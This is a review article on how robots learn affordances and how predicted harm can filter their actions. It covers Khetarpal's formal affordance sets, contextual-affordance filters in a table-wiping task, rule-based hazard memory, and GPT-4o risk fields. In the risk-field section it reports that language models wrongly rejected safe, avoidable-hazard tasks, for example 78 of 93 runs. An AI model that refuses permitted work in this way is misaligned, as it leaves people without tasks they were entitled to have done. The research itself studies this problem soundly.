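A rough region is sometimes enough, since a robot needs only one good place to grip. *RAAP* (2026) reports that a real robot opened an unfamiliar drawer in 17 of 20 trials and a cabinet in 16 of 20, although it had not trained on cabinets. In *VoxAfford* (2026), a robot arm succeeded in 33 of 50 attempts with five kinds of object that were absent from its training data. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with a pan and 8 of 10 with a cup that had a handle, but only 5 of 10 with a cup that had none. With ten trials each,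 the difference between the cups could be luck, though it fits the idea that the system does best where a handle or rim stands out. The arm also succeeded in only 5 of 10 attempts with a ladle, so having a handle isn't enough to ensure a high success rate.

Affordances transfer best for parts whose shape makes their use obvious. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that predicted grasping regions on new objects fell on the handles of tools and mugs. It also states that a gripper can wrap around an object only if the object is rounded and narrower than the gripper's opening, so a vase 100 millimetres across would fit a gripper that opens to 140 millimetres but not one that opens to 85.

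### Properties that a picture doesn't show

A pan's handle looks much the same whether the pan is cold or has just come off the stove. Some hidden properties change what the robot can do. Şahin and colleagues give the example of a red ball glued to a table, which doesn't roll although balls generally do. They suggest a separate system to remember such exceptions, but the robot has to encounter each one first, because it can't infer from the red ball whether the blue one next to it is glued too.

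Other hidden properties don't prevent an action but change how bad it would be. A glass vase and an acrylic copy can both be toppled, but only the glass one is likely to shatter. A vase may also be equally easy to lift whether it belongs to the robot's owner or to a guest. A model that perfectly predicts whether an action will succeed would make the same prediction for both vases in each pair.

More sensors can reveal some of this. *MuseVLA* (2026) describes a robot that chooses among non-visual sensors. In one task, it has to listen for which cloth bag contains a ringing item and put that bag in a basket. On tasks absent from its training, it succeeded 66.7% of the time with pretraining on synthetic data and 27.1% without. A thermal camera could presumably identify the hot pan. Fragility is harder to detect because a robot can't easily test for it without risking the object, but a model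 trained on many pictures of glassware can make a reasonable guess.

Sensors can't detect who owns an object. A name on a lunchbox or a bag beside someone's chair gives a clue, but ownership depends on facts about people, and the robot may have to be told. Testing in a simulator rebuilt from camera images can show that a hook will hold a key ring, but not that the keys belong to someone else.

### Signals that a prediction is unreliable

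If a robot could tell which of its affordance predictions were doubtful, it could hand those cases to a slower model or to a person. A4D does this explicitly. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as points in the same space. For each affordance a, the system takes the point for its description, z_a, and the point for its opposite, z_ā, such as "movable" and "immovable". The line from z_ā to z_a has direction u = z_a − z_ā. For a picture with point z, the system computes

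λ = ⟨z − z_ā, u⟩ / ‖u‖²

The numerator is the inner product, so λ measures how far the picture falls along the line from "immovable" (0) to "movable" (1). Anything above ½ counts as movable. Siva and colleagues convert λ into a probability by comparing scores with the correct answers on a separate set of labelled pictures. The system treats its answer as uncertain if this probability lies between τ and 1 − τ, where τ is an error tolerance that the user sets. With τ at 0.1, any probability between 10% and 90% counts as uncertain.

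Uncertain cases go to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose labels were wrong about 15% of the time. Siva and colleagues tested this handover on new types of object with known affordances, where GPT-5.4's best overall accuracy was 79.4%, below A4D's 86.3%. GPT-5.4 could still help there if it does better than A4D on the cases that are hard for A4D. The case for using it is much clearer for new affordances, where it scored 83% to 85% and A4D only about 61%.

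A bigger gap is that the system estimates uncertainty only for the affordances it considers. It can give an uncertain estimate of whether a vase is movable without assessing whether it is breakable. A4D can add new affordances by prompting a vision-language model to propose some, but the prompt requests those relevant to the task. For a robot wiping a table, "wipeable" is a more obvious suggestion than "shatters if it falls". Once somebody thinks of an affordance, adding it takes few labelled examples. With just 16, average accuracy on an affordance left out of training rose from about 70% to over 92%. A developer who wanted a robot to recognise breakable things would therefore need few pictures, but would first have to realise that breakability should be included.

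*Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (Scholz, Otte and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that chooses actions by scoring each plan on how far its predicted results are from the goal, plus a weight β times how uncertain those results are. Lower scores are better, so a large β makes the agent prefer a roundabout path with predictable results to a direct one across terrain where the results are hard to predict. This works only if the model's uncertainty is realistic, because an agent that confidently expects a vase to stay put gets no penalty for brushing past it.

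Other systems give weaker warnings or none. In A²-VLA, a failed run in the simulator indicates that the tool won't work as expected. VLAff acts on the highest point of its heatmap, and every heatmap has one, so it gives no warning when no part of the object is a sensible place to touch. Research on predicting failures, discussed later, treats this missing warning as a separate problem.

### What the tests count as success

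Nearly all of these figures measure whether the robot did what it set out to do. *Coupled Particle Filters for Robust Affordance Estimation* (2026) counts a trial as a success if the robot can grasp and move the part it selected. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials on cluttered tables and 60% on cluttered shelves. A trial would still count as a success if the robot knocked over a neighbouring object while pulling something off the shelf. *ART* (2026) ran 2,400 physical trials of grasping, pushing, dragging and leaning on 12 objects and likewise reports manipulation success.

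Cui and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier benchmarks, and their own benchmark ends a run and counts it as a failure if the robot breaches any safety constraint. This stricter scoring showed that robots often fail without causing harm. When π0.5 had to work around obstacles on a table, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs, and collisions ended only 2.7% of them. In many of the other failed runs it hesitated, wandered until time ran out or went for the wrong object.

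Obstacles with unfamiliar shapes raised the collision rate only slightly, to 3.3%, and rearranging the objects raised it to 6.3%. These rates are far below the 27% to 37% that *RoboPRO* found in cluttered homes and offices, though the comparison is loose because the two benchmarks use different tasks and count collisions differently. Cui and colleagues trained their models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which may have helped.

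Scholz and colleagues describe an exception to success-based learning, a 2020 system by Qi and colleagues. Its agent moved through a video game with dangerous areas and recorded where it was harmed and where it was not. The system traced these experiences back to the pixels the agent had seen, trained a network to recognise similar places, and gave the resulting map to a route planner. This is the loop the wheeled robot used, with harm as the recorded effect. The system recorded only harm to the agent itself, so a robot meant to protect a vase would also need a record of damage to other things, such as the one the damage meter in *OopsieVerse* provides.

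## Affordances as a formal restriction on actions

Learning the effects of actions restricts what a robot does only if someone also decides which effects count as success and how closely the real outcome must match them. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) builds both decisions into a definition of affordances for Markov decision processes. The aim was to help agents plan faster and learn from less data by ignoring actions that won't work. Safety was not the goal, so whether the same restriction also prevents harm is a separate question.

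### Intents and the affordance set

The definition starts with the intent of an action, which is the outcome the action is supposed to produce. For an action a, the intent I_a takes the current state s and returns a probability distribution over next states. The real outcome, P(· | s, a), is also a distribution over next states, so the two can be compared. Khetarpal and colleagues use the total variation distance:

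d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) = ½ Σ |I_a(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s, a)|

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no outcomes. The affordance set contains every state-action pair (s, a) for which this distance is at most ε, a tolerance between 0 and 1.

Their example is an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right. The intent of "move left" is to end up one cell further left. In an open cell this happens, so the distance is 0 and the pair belongs to the set. Beside the left wall the agent stays where it is, so the distance is 1 and the pair is not in the set for any ε below 1.

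Now suppose the floor is slippery and one move in ten leaves the agent where it was. The distance is then 0.1, so moving left is in the set if ε is 0.2 but not if ε is 0.05. A strict tolerance can leave the agent with no actions, so the theory assumes that every state keeps at least one action.

An action can be in the set and still be a bad idea. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed. Like the affordance of Gibson's postbox, this one doesn't depend on what anyone currently wants. An agent can therefore reuse it when the reward changes, but the set doesn't identify which workable actions the agent should avoid.

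### How much task reward the agent can lose

An agent can simplify its planning by assuming that each action produces exactly its intent. The first theorem limits what this costs:

lost value ≤ 2εγRmax / (1 − γ)²

The lost value is the gap between the best possible policy and the policy that looked best in the simplified model, with both running in the real environment. Rmax is the largest reward available in one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest mismatch between intent and outcome over all state-action pairs. (The theorem adds up the differences without halving them, which makes its ε twice the distance defined above. Because rewards are never negative here, the bound holds on either reading.)

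The discounted return from any state is at most Rmax/(1 − γ), so a mismatch of ε at one step can change the agent's value estimate by at most εγRmax/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ). The formula also has a factor of 2 because the agent can both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses.

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 1.8, so the agent loses at most 18% of the largest possible value, which is 10. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε or γ increases. At ε = 0.06, the bound is 10.8, which is more than the agent could lose. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the planning horizon roughly ten times as long, and even with ε = 0.01 the bound is then 198, while the largest possible value is 100.

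The bound also omits the loss from removing an action the agent needs, because the theorem's ε is the largest mismatch over all pairs, including those the affordance set would drop. Suppose the only route to the goal crosses a patch of ice where moves succeed half the time. A tolerance of 0.1 removes those moves, so the agent never reaches the goal.

When Khetarpal and colleagues tested unreliable moves on the grid, the agent generally lost more value as they tightened the tolerance. The increase was uneven because the predictions for the remaining actions also became more accurate. When every move was reliable, the agent lost no value at any tolerance.

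### Small sets and precise sets

Most agents have to estimate the effects of their actions from limited data. The second theorem covers this case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

lost value ≤ 2Rmax / (1 − γ)² × (2γε + √(ln(2|AF||Π| / δ) / 2n))

Here |AF| is the number of pairs in the affordance set, |Π| is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal using only those pairs, and n is the number of observations of each pair. The first term in the brackets comes from inaccurate intents. The second comes from limited data, and it grows with the number of policies because the more there are, the more likely it is that one looks good by chance.

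One example is a grid of 25 cells with γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 observations of each state-action pair. If all four moves are available everywhere, there are up to 4²⁵ policies and the data term contributes 9.3 to the bound. With two moves per cell, it contributes 7.1. The restriction reduces the data term by 2.2, but intents that are off by just over 0.006 would cancel this reduction.

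A designer therefore has to compromise between accurate predictions and fast learning. Intents that match reality closely tend to let more pairs into the set, so the agent needs more data. A few rough intents give a small set that is quick to learn, but the agent then plans with poor predictions. Khetarpal and colleagues found this trade-off in a 19-by-19 maze where moves were more reliable in some places than others. A medium-sized set lost the least value with 25 to 200 short practice runs, and larger sets did better with more data.

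*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to actions that last several steps, such as driving a taxi across a small grid to collect a passenger. The taxi task had 500 states and 75 such actions, which made 37,500 state-action pairs. The researchers kept only the 4,000 pairs that ended with picking up or dropping a passenger at one of four designated stops. Learning a model from these pairs alone took much less data. But if the agent learned from all the pairs and applied the restriction only when planning, its success rate didn't improve.

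This second result is mildly encouraging for safety, because a safety filter would probably act at the planning stage. The restriction removed nearly nine tenths of the pairs there without noticeably reducing the taxi's performance. But the researchers had picked the set by hand to suit the task, and a filter that removed dangerous actions might well remove useful ones too.

Some uses of affordances don't forbid anything. *The Paradox of Choice* (Nica, Khetarpal and Precup, 2022) compares "hard" attention, which removes every option below a threshold, with "soft" attention, which only makes unpromising options less likely. Soft attention would be a weak safeguard, since an agent that acts often enough will eventually choose an unlikely option. Hard attention can be too restrictive, and the stricter thresholds left some states with no options. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed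 to finish its task, but a cautious agent could treat having no options as a reason to stop.

### Where harm fits in

Both 2020 theorems bound only the loss of task reward, not harm. The wiping robot's reward has no term for the vase, so even if its intents matched reality perfectly (ε = 0), the robot could smash the vase without violating either guarantee.

The actions that affordances exclude aren't especially dangerous either. The grid agent can't move left beside the wall because the move achieves nothing, which also makes it one of the agent's safest actions. A sweep that cleans the table but knocks the vase off does achieve something, so it may well remain in the set.

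Whether a sweep that knocks over a vase remains an available action depends on how someone writes its intent. Under the 2020 definition, an intent describes the complete next state, including the vase. Suppose the intent is that the cloth ends up ten centimetres further on and everything else stays as it was. If the vase always falls, the outcome never matches the intent, so the distance between them is 1 and the definition excludes the sweep. The definition can therefore exclude side effects in principle. But a sweep also moves crumbs and dampens the wood, so whoever writes the intent would have to list which other changes are acceptable, which is close to the frame problem again.

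In their learning experiment, Khetarpal and colleagues used a much simpler test. A small neural network learned to predict whether a push would move an agent left, right, up or down in a room with a wall. A push counted as completing its intent if the agent moved far enough in the intended direction, and the test ignored everything else. If the room had contained a vase, a push that knocked it over would still have counted as a success. The paper mentions modelling the long-term side effects of actions that match no intent only as future work.

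The learned set did help with unfamiliar actions. The network trained on pushes of up to 0.5 units, and the researchers then tried a push of 0.75 towards a wall. An ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass straight through the wall, whereas the affordance check rejected the push before the model made a prediction. An agent could use the same check to avoid relying on predictions about actions that won't work, which is a modest benefit.

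The tolerance ε causes another problem. If a sweep has a 1% chance of toppling the vase and otherwise goes as intended, its distance is 0.01, so it belongs to the set whenever ε is at least 0.01. Over 100 such sweeps, the chance of toppling the vase at least once is 63%. A 1% chance of leaving a streak on the table would give the same distance, because total variation measures how often the outcome differs from the intent, not how bad the difference is.

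The 2021 version can capture more because its intents can describe everything that happens while an action runs. It could distinguish lifting a vase straight up from swinging it out over the floor, even if the vase ends up in the same place. In practice, Khetarpal and colleagues expect most useful intents to describe only how the action ends.

Harm can also arise in two steps. Moving the vase to the edge of the table breaks nothing, but it makes the vase much easier to knock off later. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) object in *AGWM* that the 2020 theory treats affordances as static. This seems only half right, because the set of affordances already depends on the state and can therefore record that a vase near the edge affords toppling. However, the theory has no separate means of predicting how an action will change later affordances.

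Zhang and colleagues give a game-playing agent a graph of prerequisites. In one game, the agent can mine stone only after it has made a wooden pickaxe. In another, drinking a potion lets it cross lava. In the potion game, a conventional model's prediction error grew 73.7-fold between the first and eighth imagined steps, compared with 5.5-fold for the model with the graph, averaged over three training runs. The structure of the graph was fixed in advance in the games, and a household version would need a graph of which actions make which accidents possible.

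### Intents that outlast the task

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) separates two kinds of intent. A task-agnostic intent depends on the agent's body and surroundings. For example, a robot with a gripper can pick up a visible red block with nothing on top of it, whether its task is to build a tower, clear the table or sort by colour. A task-specific intent makes sense only for certain tasks. Stacking the red block on a blue one is useful for building a stack but may be wrong if the blocks belong in a box.

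To make "works across tasks" precise, the paper assumes a probability distribution over tasks. It calls a set of affordances δ-robust if, for each pair in the set and a task drawn at random from the distribution,

P(mismatch ≥ ζ) ≤ δ

where ζ plays the role that ε played in 2020. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, picking up an uncovered block may miss its intent by 0.1 or more in at most one task in 20.

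In this theory, task-agnostic intents are the strongest candidate for describing safe behaviour in a way that still applies when the task changes. A developer could specify once that lifting a vase should leave it whole and upright, and the robot could apply this in every later task.

The guarantee holds only for tasks from the stated distribution, though. If the distribution consists of block puzzles, the guarantee doesn't extend to a kitchen. Even within the distribution, the permitted failures can all fall in one kind of task, because δ is a share of all tasks. A robot that lifts vases safely in 95% of tasks could satisfy the definition with δ = 0.05 while breaking a vase in every task that involves thin glass.

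### The world model in a competent agent's policy

The 2026 paper also proves that an agent that reliably completes long sequences of subtasks must have a partial world model encoded in its policy. The model is partial because it gives the environment's transition probabilities only for afforded pairs. The theorem builds on *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proved a similar result for the whole environment.

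In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices and watches what it does. Suppose that picking up a block succeeds 90% of the time. The agent must attempt the pick-up 100 times, and its first move commits it to betting either that at most k attempts will succeed or that more than k will. A competent agent bets on more than 50 when k is 50, and on at most 98 when k is 98. As k increases, it switches bets somewhere near 90, so the observer can estimate the success rate without looking inside the agent.

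The typical error of the recovered probabilities is at most

φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)))

where n measures how long a sequence of subtasks the agent can handle and ζ is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For n = 100 and ζ = 0.1, φ is about 0.055. As long as the agent misses this standard on fewer than half of the tasks, errors much larger than φ become exponentially unlikely.

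An error of 0.055 is small for a pick-up that succeeds 90% of the time, but it may be too large for rare accidents. A sharper formula in the proof, which accounts for the event's probability, gives an error of about 1.1 percentage points for a 1% chance of breaking something, so the model could estimate the risk as zero. Richens and colleagues also note that a capable but imperfect agent may never have to learn about unlikely transitions.

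Two of the theorem's assumptions limit its use for safety even more:

- **Every state must be reachable from every other state.** A broken vase can't become whole again, so a room with a breakable vase violates this. The theorem leaves out exactly the kind of change that a safety constraint should prevent.
- **Only the goals change between tasks.** The transition probabilities stay the same, whereas moving to a new home with unfamiliar objects changes them. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

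*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes other assumptions of the 2025 theorem. The result now covers agents that act partly at random and environments they can only partly observe, and it requires competence at fewer goals. It still assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

The theorems also show only that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorems don't show how the agent uses it, and an agent may know that a vase will break but have no reason to care. The researchers suggest that people could extract such models and use them to make agents safer. If the model covers breakages, a developer might then check a plan for them before the robot carries it out.

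### Block-stacking experiments

Khetarpal and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model served as the world model, predicting the result of each action. In the "full" version, the search could try any action. In the "partial" version, the language model first proposed actions that satisfied four hand-written rules, and the search could try only those. Each search ran at most four simulations, and every figure is an average over four random seeds.

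| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steps to finish the task | never finished within 10 | 5 |
| 5 | Reward when the robot acted on its search | 0.79 (± 0.25) | 1.56 (± 0.45) |
| 7 | Reward when the robot acted on its search | −0.84 (± 0.11) | 0.21 (± 0.62) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations. The partial model did better at every size, and the gaps are larger than the spread. But four seeds are very few, and with seven blocks the partial model's average is small compared with its spread. With three blocks, the restriction did not reduce the number of calls to the language model. The partial model made about 43 calls and the full model 40, because proposing actions also takes calls. A version with perfectly accurate affordances made about 16 and finished in two steps.

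Accurate affordances therefore matter a lot. In a separate test, the researchers gave the search a perfect world model but made the list of affordable actions less accurate, and performance fell sharply. They call the worst results "catastrophic failures", meaning that the search failed at the task; none of the experiments measured damage.

The four rules are examples of task-agnostic intents. Under the first, a block is movable only if its colour is present and nothing is on top of it. The other three concern where the robot may put a block down, such as in an empty spot or on a block that it overlaps sufficiently. The first rule happens to prevent accidents in which the robot pulls a block out from under another. But it would also count a vase at the edge of a table as movable, because nothing is on top of the vase. None of the rules covers weight, fragility or the edge of the table, so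 someone would have to think of adding them.

### Searching outside the list

Omitting an action from the list of affordances affects search and safety differently. Suppose a robot has 50 possible actions, and only one sequence of four actions completes its task. If it picks actions at random, it needs 50⁴, or 6.25 million, attempts on average. If the list limits it to five actions that include all four steps, it needs only 5⁴, or 625. If the list omits any of those steps, the robot will never succeed.

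Khetarpal and colleagues solve this by giving some probability to actions outside the list. At each step, the search picks from the list with probability 1 − c and from everything else with probability c. Since nobody knows the best c in advance, the search draws a new one before each attempt from values evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Their second theorem shows that for sequences of length L, this takes at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as using the best c for each task, or about 30 times as many for four steps. In the example, the robot would need at most about 19,000 attempts if the list is complete and 1.6 million if one step is missing, both well below 6.25 million.

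Deliberately trying actions outside the list is a sensible way to keep the search from getting stuck, but a safety constraint needs the opposite. If an action is missing from a list of safe actions, the robot should leave it alone or ask. Averaged over the possible values of c, half of the actions the search picks come from outside the list, and about 77% of four-step plans would contain at least one such action. This does no harm while the robot only imagines the plans, but it would need a separate safety check before carrying one out, which the paper doesn't provide.

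## Using predicted harm to rule out actions

To check a plan before carrying it out, a robot must predict what each action would do in the current state and have a standard for which results are unacceptable. It can then rule out the actions with unacceptable results and choose among the rest. A group at the University of Hamburg built a simple version of this between 2014 and 2016, for a task very similar to the wiping robot's.

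### A cup on a table

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback and Affordances*, simulated a robot cleaning a table that has a cup on it. The table has a left side, a right side and a "home" spot for the sponge. The robot can pick up an object, put one down, move its hand or wipe whatever is under its hand. It can wipe the empty side first, but then it has to put the sponge away, carry the cup to the clean side and fetch the sponge again to wipe the other side. The job takes at least 15 actions.

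The researchers call any state from which the robot can no longer finish its task a failed state. If the robot wipes where the cup stands, for example, the cup may shatter. One robot learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for finishing and −1 for reaching a failed state. After about 4,000 attempts, it succeeded only 40% of the time. With a preprogrammed filter that removed every action leading to a failed state, the robot cleaned the table reliably after fewer than 150 attempts.

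A preprogrammed filter is possible only if the programmer knows the result of every action, so the group next tried to predict the results. The usual formula in robotics, effect = f(object, action), leaves out something important. Wiping the right side cleans it if the cup is on the left, but may break the cup if the cup is on the right. Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2016), in *Learning Contextual Affordances with an Associative Neural Architecture*, therefore included the current state:

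effect = f(state, object, action)

They call this a contextual affordance. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2016), in *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances*, used it to restrict a learning robot as follows:

1. A neural network receives the current state, an action and an object. It outputs the number of the next state, or −1 if the robot should not attempt the action.
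2. The robot collects every action with a valid next state in a set, A_s.
3. It usually takes the action in A_s with the highest learned value, Q(s, a). One time in ten it picks an action at random, but still from A_s.

A_s resembles the affordance set of the formal theory, but it excludes actions that end in a failed state rather than actions that don't achieve their intent. With the filter, no attempt ended in a failed state, and the robot got close to the 15-action minimum in fewer than 100 attempts. Without the filter, its success rate reached only 35%, even in additional tests.

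These results depend on a lot of advance knowledge. Cruz and colleagues coded all the failed states by hand and took the actions that led to them from an earlier run without the filter. A simulated robot had therefore already made the mistakes that the filter prevented. The network in the companion paper trained on 368 examples covering every possible state and action, and classified all of them correctly. It had memorized these examples, which is no evidence that it could predict what would happen to an unfamiliar object.

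A failed state also differs from a harmful one. Breaking the cup counts as a failure because the researchers modelled the task so that the robot couldn't finish afterwards. If a vase fell to the floor but left the table free for wiping, the robot could still finish, so this would not be a failure under the formal definition.

### Larger tables and imperfect predictions

Later work kept the cleaning task. *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, Parisi and Wermter, 2018) added audio-visual advice from a trainer and got the best results by combining that advice with the filter. *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios* (Ye, Sandoval and colleagues, 2024) tried the filter on larger tables, again in simulation.

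The researchers divided the table into a grid of cells, which makes the number of states grow quickly. A row of seven cells has 2⁷ patterns of clean and dirty. They reserved eight codes each for the positions of the arm, the cup and the sponge, and the gripper can hold the cup, the sponge or nothing. This gives 2⁷ × 8³ × 3 = 196,608 states, compared with 46 usable states for the original table.

Ye and colleagues generated failure predictions artificially, making 90% of them correct, instead of training a model to predict failures. A filter then let the robot explore only the actions predicted to be safe. On a row of six cells, a standard learner failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps, while the learner with the filter reached an average reward of 0.75.

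It is hard to tell from this how many cups the robot would have broken. The robot received a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for reaching a failed state and −0.01 for every other step. A robot that always finished in 26 steps would average 0.75, but a robot that finished faster and sometimes broke the cup could have the same average. Ye and colleagues don't report breakages separately. They describe the work as an early exploration and say that a real version would need a more dexterous arm and tests with people nearby.

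In these experiments, the filter let the robot avoid a known harm without causing it first. It added no information about what people want, because the reward already included a penalty for breaking the cup.

### Scenes that become dangerous once the robot plans to act

A programmer can list the failed states of a table with 46 states, but not those of a kitchen. Several systems from 2026 use more general descriptions of hazards and assess the scene together with what the robot is about to do. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) shows why this is necessary with an example in which someone asks a robot to put the metal tools into a storage bin. The request is ordinary and the steel wrenches are harmless on the workbench, but an active MRI scanner is behind them, and carrying steel near its magnet is dangerous.

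Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, call such hazards intent-conditioned negative affordances. By "intent" they mean the robot's next planned action, not the expected outcome that the word refers to in the formal theory. Their example is a fragile item on a counter, which is safe until the robot plans to wipe there. They write the test for a hazard as

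h(b, a) = 1 if r(b, a) = 1 for at least one rule r in R, and 0 otherwise

where b is what the robot believes about the scene, a is the planned action and R is a set of predefined rules. The system therefore still depends on a list, but the list contains kinds of situation instead of individual objects. One rule applies whenever the robot is about to put food on a dusty or stained surface, whichever food and surface they are. Other rules cover hazards that last, such as an open fridge or a running tap, which the robot has to deal with before it finishes.

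The list took little work to make. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn 20 general safety principles into 14 rules about planned actions and six about lasting hazards. People then checked the rules in about an hour.

At each step, the system works like this:

1. A vision-language model, the planner, chooses an action and also names the one it expects to take next.
2. The robot carries out the first action, and another model updates a graph of the objects, their states and their positions relative to each other.
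3. The system compares the graph and the expected next action with the rules.
4. If a rule matches, the planner receives instructions for removing the hazard and an example of how the robot did so before. If none matches, it carries on as usual.

Here the robot can move the fragile item and then wipe the counter, whereas the earlier filter would have removed "wipe the counter" from its options.

Sima and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated household tasks from the IS-Bench benchmark. The instructions are harmless, but hazards come up as the robot carries them out. A task counts as safely completed only if the robot also deals with every hazard resulting from its actions. The table compares their system with planners that had no special safety method and with planners that received general safety tips and had to reason about safety at every step.

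| Planner | Method | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 69.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Safety tips | 57.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Rules and instructions | 71.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | None | 77.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | Safety tips | 71.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | Rules and instructions | 81.3% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 88.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Safety tips | 82.0% | 46.0% |

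Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gains from the rules and instructions are large. General tips made all three planners complete fewer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks but did only about a quarter of them safely without help, which suggests that a more capable planner isn't necessarily safer.

Sima and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When Qwen3-VL-8B received only the matching rule, without instructions for dealing with the hazard, it completed 28.1% of tasks safely instead of 48.7%. With the scene graph alone, it completed 28.0% safely. The graph raised the share of hazards dealt with only from 17.2% to 19.2% among those that the robot has to remove before it acts. The planner apparently needed instructions for dealing with a hazard as well as a description of the room.

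The instructions improved over 60 practice tasks, and safe completion on 90 other tasks rose from 20.0% to 42.2%. One early instruction was to close the fridge as soon as possible, so the robot closed it before taking out a peach and had to open it again. The later instruction was to take out what was needed first. The rules stayed the same, so the robot got better at handling the hazards on its list but didn't discover new ones.

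The list of 20 rules is also incomplete, covering about 80% of the 388 hazards in the benchmark. The graph has only eight changeable states, such as hot, wet and open, and three spatial relations (inside, on top of and next to), so it can't represent that a vase is close to the edge of a table. Developers can extend the vocabulary, but they first have to notice what is missing. The researchers also warn that the model sometimes misses small or partly hidden objects, in which case the right rule never applies.

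### Turning dangerous pairs of objects into regions to avoid

A robot could also do without a list of hazards and rely on what a pretrained model knows about everyday objects. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, do this for a robot arm. The arm's ordinary controller knows nothing about hazards, and the system corrects its movements in five steps:

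1. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a picture of the scene, and decides whether the robot should do the task at all. It should reject putting a metal cup in a microwave, since no choice of path makes that safe.
2. If the task can go ahead, the model lists pairs of objects that are dangerous together and how to keep them apart. For a coffee cup that has to go next to a laptop, it returns (cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above). It can choose from five restrictions: avoid above, below, inside, between or collision.
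3. An image-segmentation model and a depth camera locate the laptop in three dimensions. "Avoid above" extends its shape upwards into a pillar.
4. The system smooths the pillar into a continuous risk field.
5. An obstacle-avoidance method steers the cup around the field.

The risk field tells the robot how close a point x is to the dangerous region. The system first computes a density ρ(x), which is high inside the pillar and fades outside it, and then converts it:

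Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

Here ρ_ref is the density at the pillar's surface and κ controls how far the field's influence extends. Γ is 1 at the surface, less than 1 inside and more than 1 outside. With κ = 1, Γ is about 0.31 at a point with twice the surface density and about 1.69 at a point with half the surface density. A cup can stick out over the laptop even if the gripper doesn't, so the system draws a box around the cup, checks Γ at the box's centre, corners and faces, and uses the lowest value.

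Sosa Guzmán and colleagues ran simulations comparing this with the same obstacle avoidance given no knowledge of hazards. The table shows how often the arm finished without entering a dangerous region.

| Scene | Obstacle avoidance only | With risk fields |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer with a plant nearby | 0% | 80.0% |
| Moving a coffee cup next to a laptop | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Moving a dripping raw steak | 0% | 57.6% |
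| Three similar scenes without a hazard (average) | 100% | 97.0% |
| All six scenes | 51.7% | 81.4% |

The overall averages understate the benefit, because half the scenes contain no hazard and almost any method does well on them. In the three hazardous scenes, the risk fields raised safe success from about 3% to 66%. In only five runs per scene on a real arm, the arm with the risk fields moved the cup safely every time and the steak four times out of five, compared with once in five for obstacle avoidance alone.

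The system rejected the task in all 96 dangerous runs and in none of the 183 runs where the robot could do the task safely. But there were only three dangerous tasks: the metal cup, a fork in a toaster, and soap poured into a mug that someone wanted to drink from. The result also depended on requiring GPT-4o to answer by calling one of a fixed set of functions, such as "avoid above". When GPT-4o received the same picture but could answer freely, it rejected the task in 78 of the 93 runs where the hazard was avoidable.

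With the fixed functions, the share of hazards missed varied widely by model: 3.8% for GPT-6, 7.5% for GPT-4o, 10.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 60.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A format that helps one model can evidently make another worse, since Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 23.6% of hazards with the functions and only 0.7% without them. Without them, however, it also wrongly rejected 10.9% of tasks.

For the wiping robot, the system could put an "avoid collision" region around the vase without a hand-written rule about vases. But it builds the field from one picture taken at the start, so the field would not include a vase put down a minute later. The five restrictions also do not cover hazards that depend on time or earlier actions, which Sosa Guzmán and colleagues leave to future work.

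### The same idea in written advice

A language model that doesn't control a robot can still cause physical harm if someone follows its advice. *AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver whose assistant suggests replying to a text message straight away. The driver is physically able to type, but typing takes attention away from the road.

AURA has the language model criticise its own first attempts and then write several new answers. A second model scores each reasoning step in these answers for logic and for unsafe actions, and the system returns the answer with the best average score. When AURA chose from eight candidates, another language model judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers at least as safe as a reference answer, up from 28%, and 80% of InternLM3-8B's, up from 42%. People who compared 100 pairs of answers found AURA's safer 81% of the time.

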